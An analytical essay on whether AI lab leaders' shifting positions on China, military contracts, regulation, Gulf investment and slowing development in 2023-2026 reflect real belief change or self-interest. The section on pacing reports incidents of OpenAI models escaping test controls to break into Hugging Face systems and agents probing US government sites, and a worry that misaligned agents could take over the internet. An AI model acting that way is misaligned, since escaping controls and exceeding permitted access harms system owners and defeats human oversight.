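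That reason appeared over the following months. In July 2024, Altman published a Washington Post op-ed that described a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, according to GZERO Media (2024). In October, OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should lead in AI and that the technology could help them "deter adversaries". It again gave the DARPA project as an example, this time to argue for democratic leadership.

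In December OpenAI agreed to help the defense company Anduril detect, assess and respond to drone attacks. Anduril's announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), warned that the United States could lose its technological edge if it ceded ground to China. Altman's statement in the announcement mentioned protecting American troops and upholding democratic values but not China.

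| Date | What OpenAI accepted | Main reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Some military customers, but no weapons | A clearer policy, cybersecurity projects |
| December 2024 | Defense against drones | Protecting troops, the race with China |
| February 2026 | Use on classified Pentagon systems | Adversaries' use of AI, calming a dispute between the Pentagon and the labs |
| July 2026 | Some targeting and offensive operations, with human judgment | Democracies' need for AI that their adversaries will have |

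On the evidence available, OpenAI's leaders changed the policy in January 2024 and made the argument about China afterward, though they may have been thinking about China at the time without mentioning it. They then used the argument to support steps that went further than the original change. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, had predicted something like this when she told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations as long as OpenAI defined weapons narrowly.

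The agreement of February 2026 is harder to explain by a foreign threat. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the agreement hours after President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had wanted guarantees against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed "growing threats from potential adversaries" as part of its first reason for signing. Those threats had not changed that day, but Anthropic, a competitor, had just lost the government as a customer. OpenAI's second reason, calming the dispute, fits the timing better.

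The company also said it had held off on classified work until its safeguards were ready. If so, it had been preparing for some time, and the dispute may have affected only when it signed. Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates 'opportunistic and sloppy' Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Altman admitted the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI soon added an explicit ban on using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

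The Pentagon had also signed contracts with Google and Musk's xAI in 2025, so American forces would probably have had advanced AI even if OpenAI had refused. A refusal therefore seems less harmful to national defense, but also less useful for keeping AI out of war. Companies often justify taking such work by saying that refusing would do little to prevent this use.

By July 2026, OpenAI no longer ruled out offensive operations in principle, and it described uses related to targeting as "not categorically disallowed". It attributed the change to developments in AI capabilities, safeguards and "the global threat environment", without specifying which threats had grown since October 2024, when it still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people. The company also argued that elected governments, rather than private companies, should decide how to defend their citizens, a reason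 that would hold without any rivalry with China.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, Google faced an outcry over Project Maven, its contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage. It let the contract lapse and promised that year not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts. Google removed both commitments on February 4, 2025.

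In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies now had principles of their own. They described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead. They didn't name China or tell readers that Google had dropped its old pledges. In a letter to the company, Senator Ed Markey complained that the closest they came to saying so was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

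The timing fits several explanations. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration. The change also came about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. But Google was interested in military customers before either event. Markey's letter cited a 2021 WIRED article about the company's warmer relations with the Pentagon.

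Competition with China gives Google a much better reason for dropping its weapons pledge than its surveillance pledge. If hostile armies are adopting AI, a democracy's army may need it too, and a supplier that refuses all weapons work could leave it worse equipped. But the surveillance pledge, as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), ruled out only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". A company that wants democracies to lead because they respect human rights does nothing for that goal by withdrawing such a promise. Google's new principles do refer to international law and human rights, which may cover much of the same ground. If so, dropping the surveillance pledge may have mattered little, but competition still doesn't explain why Google did it.

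### Altman on licensing

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for strict regulation. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quotes him as proposing an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted models tested before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, and said the United States should act first but "we do need something global". Six days later OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

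Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. This contradicts his earlier proposal, since a license is a form of approval. At the same hearing, however, he accepted that there must be some guardrails, agreed with a risk-based approach, and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

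New evidence could explain part of the reversal. DeepSeek had released R1 in the meantime. Altman told the senators that American models were ahead by "not a huge amount of time", and a delay matters more when the lead is short.

But other parts of his testimony supported his old position. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term. In 2023 he had wanted licenses for the most capable systems because he thought they could cause serious harm. If those systems were now only a few years away, oversight had become more urgent, and so had staying ahead. The statement doesn't explain why staying ahead should outweigh oversight, and it doesn't mention his licensing proposal.

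Other executives who faced the same competition were less wary of outside rules. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST, the federal standards agency, needed to set standards for AI, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Su, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Michael Intrator of the computing company CoreWeave all answered yes. Their answers show that someone can worry about China without sharing Altman's view of regulation. Standards are milder than licenses, though, so the three might still have opposed pre-approval.

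Altman's audience had also changed. According to Fortune (2025), lawmakers at the 2023 hearing had mostly wanted to discuss safety. The 2025 hearing was about "Winning the AI Race", and its chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that America had to beat China and should avoid European-style rules. Altman put aside his prepared remarks and said Cruz had inspired him. He would have behaved this way whether he was fitting his message to the people in power or had come to agree with Cruz.

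The 2024 op-ed gives limited evidence about why Altman changed course. He was already writing about a race with authoritarian states before Trump won the election and before R1 appeared, so neither event gave him the idea. But he was still calling for new models of global governance then, and his public opposition to pre-approval seems to have come after the political change.

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

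In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The submission, signed by Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, used competition with China to support almost every request. OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state laws on the safety of advanced models. It also asked for public support for data centers, faster government purchases of AI, and controls on the chips China could buy.

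OpenAI asked the government to protect fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. It warned that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies had no fair use access, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Chinese developers may well ignore American copyright. If American companies lost fair use, they could still pay for much of their data, as OpenAI was already doing with publishers such as News Corp, but they would have to replace or do without some of it. The size of their disadvantage depends on what licenses would cost and how much worse the models would be without the missing material, and the submission doesn't estimate either.

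There was also technical evidence against the claim that the race would be over. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in the same year that new "reasoning models" learn partly from their own attempts to solve problems, and so need less outside data. He credited OpenAI with introducing the method. A year or two earlier he had counted a shortage of data among the three most likely obstacles to further progress, but he now thought that worry was "reasonably well refuted". He was talking about a general shortage of data, not copyright, and his own company had an interest in the answer. Still, if labs can work around a worldwide shortage of text, they can probably work around a smaller shortage caused by copyright.

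Less drastic steps were available too. At the May hearing, Smith supported letting newspapers negotiate collectively with AI companies, and said he wanted people to be able to make a living from their work and AI developers to have access to data. OpenAI itself asked for more government data, which would help without taking anything from authors.

At the time, OpenAI was fighting copyright suits by The New York Times and others, so a favorable policy could have saved it a lot of money. Among OpenAI's uses of the China argument, this one had an especially direct benefit to the company and some of the weakest support for the last two premises.

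### Amodei's memo on Gulf investment

On funding from the Persian Gulf, by contrast, Amodei's stated concern about authoritarian governments conflicted with Anthropic's need for capital. The company had earlier refused Saudi money on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

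He wrote that this would probably enrich "dictators", and called it "a real downside". As quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without access to that money. He concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

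This is a reversal, but there is no sign of a pretext. Amodei gave the financial reason and did not claim that the investment would be good for democracy. He said only that the alternative would be harder, so readers can ask how much harder, and whether staying at the frontier is worth the downsides. People are less likely to ask such questions when a company presents the profitable choice as the only patriotic one.

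The message is limited evidence of candor, because he wrote it for employees and it became public through a leak. Admitting that a decision is morally troubling also doesn't show that it was right, since a person can describe a bad decision accurately and still make it. And his argument had the same structure as the one about China. He held that Anthropic had to stay at the frontier because others would be there anyway, even if this meant taking money from authoritarian governments to help democracies keep their lead over such governments.

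He could answer that owning a stake in a company gives an investor much less power than controlling its hardware. In his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he had warned against building data centers in countries with "divided loyalties", which could keep them. Buying shares doesn't create that danger, though it may still bring influence.

Anthropic went ahead and took money from the Gulf. The Qatar Investment Authority took part in a $13 billion funding round that Anthropic (2025) announced that September, and Zawya reported that it invested again in two rounds in 2026. According to GIC, a Singaporean state fund that joined the second of these rounds, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, did too. Many others also invested, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's place at the frontier depended on Gulf money.

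### Whether positions moved with the evidence

If lab leaders believe the China argument because of evidence, their requests should change when the evidence does. DeepSeek's R1 was the clearest test. Lehane wrote that it showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". But he also wrote that OpenAI's proposals came from its earlier *Economic Blueprint*, first published in January 2025, a week before R1, with only the copyright section updated. The news from China made OpenAI's requests sound more urgent without changing most of them. R1 did seem to help change the company's policy on open weights, though OpenAI also had growing business reasons to change it.

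Amodei's position did not change either, but he explained why. He had supported chip controls for years, and some people now said DeepSeek's success proved they didn't work. He answered that DeepSeek's costs matched the trend he already expected, and that at any level of efficiency, a developer with more chips can build a better model. This argument is reasonable but hard to refute, because if DeepSeek had failed for lack of chips, supporters of the controls would have counted that as a success.

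The debate over export rules shows that competition with China can be used to justify opposing policies. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into three tiers and set different limits on how many advanced chips each could buy. Amodei supported the rule because it would keep chips from reaching China. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but moving more countries into the top one and lifting the caps on chips there, so that more of the world would build on American technology. Cruz wanted to scrap the rule because he thought it would hand markets to China, and he told the May hearing that Trump planned to do so.

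OpenAI's version suited its business, since Altman was offering to help other governments build data centers if they invested in OpenAI's American ones. His position on regulation did not appear to depend on whether the government kept the rule. OpenAI asked for a voluntary system in March, before the government had decided to scrap the rule, and Altman still opposed mandatory approval in May, when the government was preparing to scrap it.

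Statements by Chinese officials are weaker evidence, because they are easy to make. In November 2023 China joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither event shows that China would slow its AI companies, but both suggest that some agreement was possible. OpenAI had proposed an international inspection authority in May 2023, before either event. But its 2025 submission, written after both, proposed no agreement with China and instead sought cooperation among allies and coordinated bans on Chinese equipment.

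Amodei named the evidence that would make him more hopeful about an agreement, so his view is easier to test than a general claim that China will never slow down.

People have also used the rivalry to support opposite policies. OpenAI wanted open models so that other countries would build "on American rails", while Amodei worried about spies stealing secrets that might be worth $100 million and fit in a few lines of code. Labs have cited China as a reason to move faster and as a reason to restrict its supply of chips, which could give American developers time to be careful. These positions can be compatible, since a country could give away its older models, guard its best ones and use chip controls to protect its lead. But the goal of staying ahead of China doesn't determine which of these policies to adopt, or how far to take them, so each recommendation needs its own evidence.

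### A useful argument can be true

Defenders of the labs have a strong case. China now produces the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the best American systems. Anyone can download them, including people an American company would refuse to serve. A lead in AI may also be hard to recover once lost, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

An argument is no weaker because it helps the person making it. A roofer who warns of a storm will sell more repairs if people believe him, but the storm may still come, and he may know more about roofs than his critics do. Lab leaders see their own unreleased models and know how quickly Chinese companies have matched earlier ones. Their interests can also coincide with the country's. If American forces need good AI, a company that sells it to them will meet that need and make money.

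Outsiders need to check labs' claims about China against evidence the labs did not produce. They also need to check whether the threat justifies what a lab is asking for, because the threat may be real and the request unnecessary. When a company uses one threat to justify military contracts, weaker regulation and free training data, citing that threat is almost no evidence that a particular request is sound.

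The labs themselves have suggested a suitable way to check the size of the lead. Lehane proposed that the government compare American AI with its competitors' AI, and Amodei wanted a federal body to test models, including DeepSeek's, for national security risks. If that body published regular estimates, Congress would not have to rely on a chief executive's word that the lead is small.

The policies that labs request because of competition with China need separate scrutiny. A lab that opposes pre-release testing could say how many weeks of delay it expects and how long a delay it would accept if the lead over China were a year. A lab that wants free use of copyrighted work could publish how much it would otherwise have to pay. A lab would be more credible if it also accepted the inconvenient consequences of the threat it describes, such as expensive security against theft or the loss of some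 foreign investors.

In September 2026, Amodei put the argument in a form that outsiders could check more easily. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down, but by no more than their lead over authoritarian governments. On that view, a measured lead of six months would be a reason to slow down for part of that time.

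## Acting at a cost and the 2026 turn toward slower AI development

When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that American labs use part of their lead to slow down, he seemed to be arguing against his own company's interest. Anthropic was one of the leading labs and was preparing to go public. People tend to believe a statement more when it could hurt the person making it, which is usually reasonable, but only if the harm is real.

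### When a cost is evidence of belief

Suppose a used-car dealer tells a customer that the hatchback she likes has a failing gearbox. He will probably lose the sale, so he most likely believes what he said. If he had praised the gearbox, she would have learned very little, since he would have praised a bad one too.

His warning is weaker evidence if he has already promised the hatchback to someone else, because then it costs him nothing. It is also weaker if he can phone the next day to say that his mechanic found nothing wrong, or if he goes on to show her a more expensive car, because he may then get back more than he gave up. Accepting a loss is good evidence of belief when the loss is real, hard to undo and not made up for elsewhere.

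Suppose looking responsible is worth b to a lab and delaying a model costs it c. A lab that cares nothing about safety will delay if c is less than b. A lab that also values the added safety, at v, will delay if c is less than b + v. Observers can therefore tell the two apart only if c is between b and b + v. If b is $1 billion and v is $3 billion, both labs would accept a $500 million delay, but only the one that values safety would accept a $2 billion delay. Neither would accept a $5 billion delay. Anything the lab gains by looking responsible, such as a higher share price, increases b, so a delay has to cost more before observers can learn much from it.

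The relevant loss is the one the lab expected when it decided, so an unexpected reward afterward doesn't make the decision less sincere. A sacrifice shows only what people believe, and they may be wrong, as the mortgage managers were about their houses.

### From "untenable" to pacing

At the start of 2026, Amodei opposed slowing AI development by much. On January 26 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that Kahn (2026) discussed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In his essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies slowed down. He allowed only for a slight slowdown, using the time gained by keeping advanced chips from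 those countries.

In February Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause training. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, had required it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Under the revised policy, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it was ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

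In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei added a reason for keeping such rules flexible. He wrote that a company that fixes its safety requirements in advance may spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter little, and miss some of the biggest risks. This is a good reason to revise a list of safeguards, but a weaker one for loosening a promise to stop when safeguards fall short, because a company can make that promise without listing the safeguards. The revision also suited Anthropic, which no longer risked having to stop while OpenAI and Google continued.

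The June essay's main proposal was binding regulation. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that required labs to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an airplane. He cited Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI could already threaten banks and infrastructure.

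In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Most of them risked little by signing, since many others signed too and they were asking for the ability to slow down later. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. John Schulman of the startup Thinking Machines wanted more, and wrote that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

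Amodei went further on September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He distinguished this from halting and said that progress would still seem fast. His plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators permanent access, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

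Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Musk, whose AI company had not joined earlier appeals, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The posts committed no one to a date or an amount of delay, so they are weak evidence of belief on their own.

OpenAI's agreement had some precedent. The company had published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18. On September 9, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that Pachocki thought labs might have to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable. Altman was also returning to an earlier position. He had asked for licensing in 2023, called mandatory approval disastrous in 2025, and was now again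 calling for regulation and independent tests before release.

### Whether the evidence was new

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident disclosed in July, in which OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

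Outside evidence supports the first reason. Anthropic had invited the evaluation group METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and in November METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI itself accounted for much of the increase, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate came out after the September essay, but Amodei could see what was happening inside his company.

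However, he had expected something like this. In the January essay he described AI's contribution to building AI as a feedback loop that was getting stronger every month, and thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. If he was nearly sure of the forecast in January, its coming true should not have changed his mind much, so it is a poor explanation for a reversal in September. If he gave it only moderate odds, he learned a lot from the summer's events.

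The Hugging Face incident was new in a stronger sense, because it happened after both the January and the June essays. Amodei admitted that it had done little economic damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every leading lab should act as if this one had happened to it, even though treating it as OpenAI's failure would have suited a competitor.

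Both reasons make slowing down more valuable, but neither answers Amodei's January objection that it was impossible. He had argued that the technology was too easy to build and that authoritarian countries would not stop, not that AI was safe enough to build at full speed. A frightening incident might make governments more willing to cooperate. Trump and Xi did agree in September to share information on AI dangers, but they met after Amodei had published his essay.

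He dealt with the January objection partly by limiting any slowdown among democracies to the length of their lead over China. But he also wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. In November he estimated that American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. American labs could not delay for two years without losing a lead that short, so a two-year delay would require either chip controls that extend the lead or the kind of agreement he had been unable to imagine in January.

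A change of mind is easier to trust when the person said in advance what would cause it. Amodei partly did this in 2025, when he said that strong evidence of AI escaping human control might make a narrow agreement with China possible. In June 2026 he wrote that AI might soon look less like an airplane and more like nuclear material, and would then need stricter measures, though he warned against getting ahead of the evidence. But his example of such a danger was biological, and he gave no measurable threshold, so he had considerable freedom to decide when stricter measures were needed.

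Anthropic's policy contained a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and the company said in November that it had reached that threshold (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). This is better evidence of a consistent standard, although the announcement came two months after the change of mind.

The record fits genuine belief change reasonably well. Amodei changed his position in stages, and he could point to events that preceded two of them, Mythos Preview before the June stage and the Hugging Face event before the September one. The fit is weaker on feasibility, where his conclusion changed more than the evidence did.

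### The claim that a pause made little sense in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked labs in an open letter to pause training their largest models for at least six months. Amodei now says the idea "made little sense back then" because labs would have had no good use for the time. Models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so trying to make AI safe by studying them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong.

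Anthropic had already made this argument in March 2023, when it wrote that its most serious concerns might arise only with systems near human level, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems. So he did not invent it in 2026 to excuse his earlier position. The argument also gave a safety-minded company a convenient reason to build powerful models, but that doesn't make it wrong.

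It covers only technical research, though. Governments and companies could have used six months in 2023 to draft laws, improve security and train evaluators. The open letter asked for shared safety rules audited by independent experts, which is similar to the first step in Amodei's plan. In his June essay, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely, and the employees who signed the July statement wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow down. Both problems would probably have been smaller if people had started on them earlier.

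A defender could answer that nobody would have passed such laws in 2023, because the dangers were still hypothetical. Amodei argued in June that rules written in 2023 might have missed the real risks. This argument about politics and foresight is plausible, but it supports the claim that a pause would have achieved little, not the claim that there was nothing to do with one.

### What the labs gave up

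Talk of pacing had a price only once someone slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic took several steps that cost them something, or could have.

| Step | Main cost | How easily undone | What might repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Outsiders may find and report failures | Anthropic can end access, but people would notice | Trust from lawmakers and customers |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Lost training time | OpenAI decides when to resume | Calmer lawmakers after its agents misbehaved |
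| OpenAI's postponed share listing | Later access to public investors' money | OpenAI can list in 2027 | More time before public scrutiny, perhaps a steadier market |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | At least six weeks in a close race | Lost weeks don't come back, but the computers can do other work | Safer model weights, goodwill |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule | New models start helping with research later | Anthropic calls it an experiment | Influence over a future law |

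The evaluators matter most for checking everything else. They were to have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the arrangement as permanent. By late November some were working inside Anthropic. They cost the company little money, but they might do it more harm by contradicting it in public. A lab that expected them to find something terrible would have been less likely to let them in.

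OpenAI stopped some training twice, first in July, after the Hugging Face attack became public. The second time, on August 7, it paused some work and slowed down its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Twenty-five days later, OpenAI described the safeguards it would need to release Astra.

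The second training pause began on September 25, within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This condition set no date, and OpenAI would judge for itself when it had been met. Almost any company would stop to look for the fault after such an incident, even one that saw no need for a general slowdown. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders believed in pacing.

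Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision delayed a chance to raise a great deal of money and meant that employees who hoped to sell their shares would have to wait. But the promise covered less than four months, and the Associated Press described the stock market at the time as jittery, so a company with doubts about the price it would get might have waited anyway.

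If Altman is right that being public makes safety work harder, Anthropic accepted that handicap for $81 billion when it listed in November. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had similarly argued after the January essay that a listing would weaken the governance Amodei considered crucial. OpenAI probably had another reason to wait if being public doesn't make safety work harder. Both companies could be right only if their situations differed, for instance because Anthropic's trust protects it from shareholders or because OpenAI had more to repair.

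### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's delay is the best single piece of evidence, because no incident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January 2027, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend.

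Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. And if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, the delay holds back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. But at that pace, the company could accept the delay and still be far ahead of its old schedule.

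Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training during the pause. If so, the pause would be like the dealer's warning about a car he had already promised to someone else. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by reporting when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining again and how it used its computers instead.

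Anthropic also made other changes that would be odd for a company interested only in appearances. It held back the general release of new advanced models until it had better ways of detecting misuse, which delayed some launches and presumably some revenue. Eadicicco (2026) reported this delay in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Managers can reverse such transfers, but that takes time, and in the meantime those people are not making models more capable.

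Some of this work would pay for itself. The company said the delay was mainly for alignment work and for protecting the model's weights, which are among its most valuable property. Even a lab indifferent to public safety would want to keep competitors from stealing them.

The 14-day rule is a much smaller sacrifice. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days. If a lab produced such a model every 120 days and could do nothing toward the next one while it waited, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 percent. The actual effect of either wait would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

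One would expect that difference from a company that sincerely wants a slowdown but fears falling behind if it goes first. One would also expect it from a company that mainly wants rules for its rivals. It is even harder to connect Hassabis's agreement to any sacrifice. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. This broke no promise, because Hassabis had endorsed only a direction, but it doesn't suggest that Google was slowing down.

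### The suspicion of other motives

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, responded to the September essays and posts by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is when companies shape rules to their own advantage.

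It was a fair test, because leading labs give up little by saying that all labs should slow down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading lab risks losing its place only if it slows down alone, since an equal slowdown would keep the leaders ahead. Leading labs may also find strict testing rules easier to afford than newcomers would.

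Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law, or for an exemption from the antitrust rules that limit agreements between competitors. Nine days after his reply appeared in the press, OpenAI paused training, though the incidents on federal websites could explain the pause. Anthropic took about 11 weeks to announce its delay. Both companies did some of what Sacks had asked, so his strongest accusation fails. That doesn't prove the opposite, because a company seeking favorable rules might accept a six-week delay to get them.

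Fear of a harsher law is a plausible motive. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Amodei's detailed proposals fit this motive only partly. He wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed shielding companies from lawsuits if they followed it. Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted protection from strict rules would have asked for weaker ones. But Transformer had accused Anthropic of watering down bills in the past, so the company's conduct when Congress negotiates a text will be better evidence of its motives than Amodei's essay.

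The elections explain the timing of the first essay, in September, better than that of Anthropic's delay, in November. The essay appeared 52 days before the midterms, and ABC News reported at the time that experts saw the labs as seeking public favor and a chance to set their own terms. Anthropic announced its delay after the vote, when it could no longer influence the result. It could still make a good impression on the new Congress, which takes office in January, the month the delay is due to end. That would be a sensible time to seek influence, but the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic planned it, because a six-week delay announced when this one was would end in January whatever the motive.

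Publicity for the listing is another motive that explains the September essay better than the November delay. The essay presented Anthropic as the careful leader and may have reassured investors before an offering that valued the company at about $1.3 trillion. The delay came 11 days after trading began, too late to help sell the shares. If investors had disliked it, the founders' and staff's own holdings would have lost value.

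Investors did not seem to dislike the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which would add well over $100 billion to the value of a company that size. On paper, that gain was many times what the delay cost. But the rise may have had other causes, since rumors of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic had been circulating all weekend. The delay would be much weaker evidence of Amodei's beliefs if he had expected the rise, but nothing shows that he did.

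Anthropic's strategy makes this problem hard to avoid. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", responsible conduct attracts recruits and customers, and other labs copy it to compete. Amodei described asking new employees who had turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. If the strategy works, the company gets back part of what it spends on safety. That is good for safety, but outsiders can then learn less about the company's beliefs from its spending.

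The companies answered the general suspicion by pointing to their records. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. That is true, and it makes it less likely that the company's position was a pose adopted for one election, although the rules it had asked for until June were much milder. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the training pause and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

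Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not say what would persuade him. The February revision gave the company more freedom to continue, so its decision to delay is better evidence of what its leaders believed in November than the same delay under a strict rule would have been. The delay is also less of a guarantee, because Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training.

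## Tests for telling updating from motivated reasoning

If Anthropic starts training its next model in January 2027, people who trust the company will probably conclude that its safety work went well, and people who don't will conclude that it could not wait any longer. Both groups would learn more if they decided beforehand what evidence they would accept.

Political scientists have the same difficulty when they try to explain a single decision. They use process tracing, which means checking rival explanations against detailed evidence, and sort that evidence by how much it can prove. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) describes "hoop" tests, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, and "smoking gun" tests, which strongly support an explanation that passes. In a burglary case, whether the suspect was in town that night is a hoop test, and whether he had the stolen watch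 is a smoking gun test. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest.

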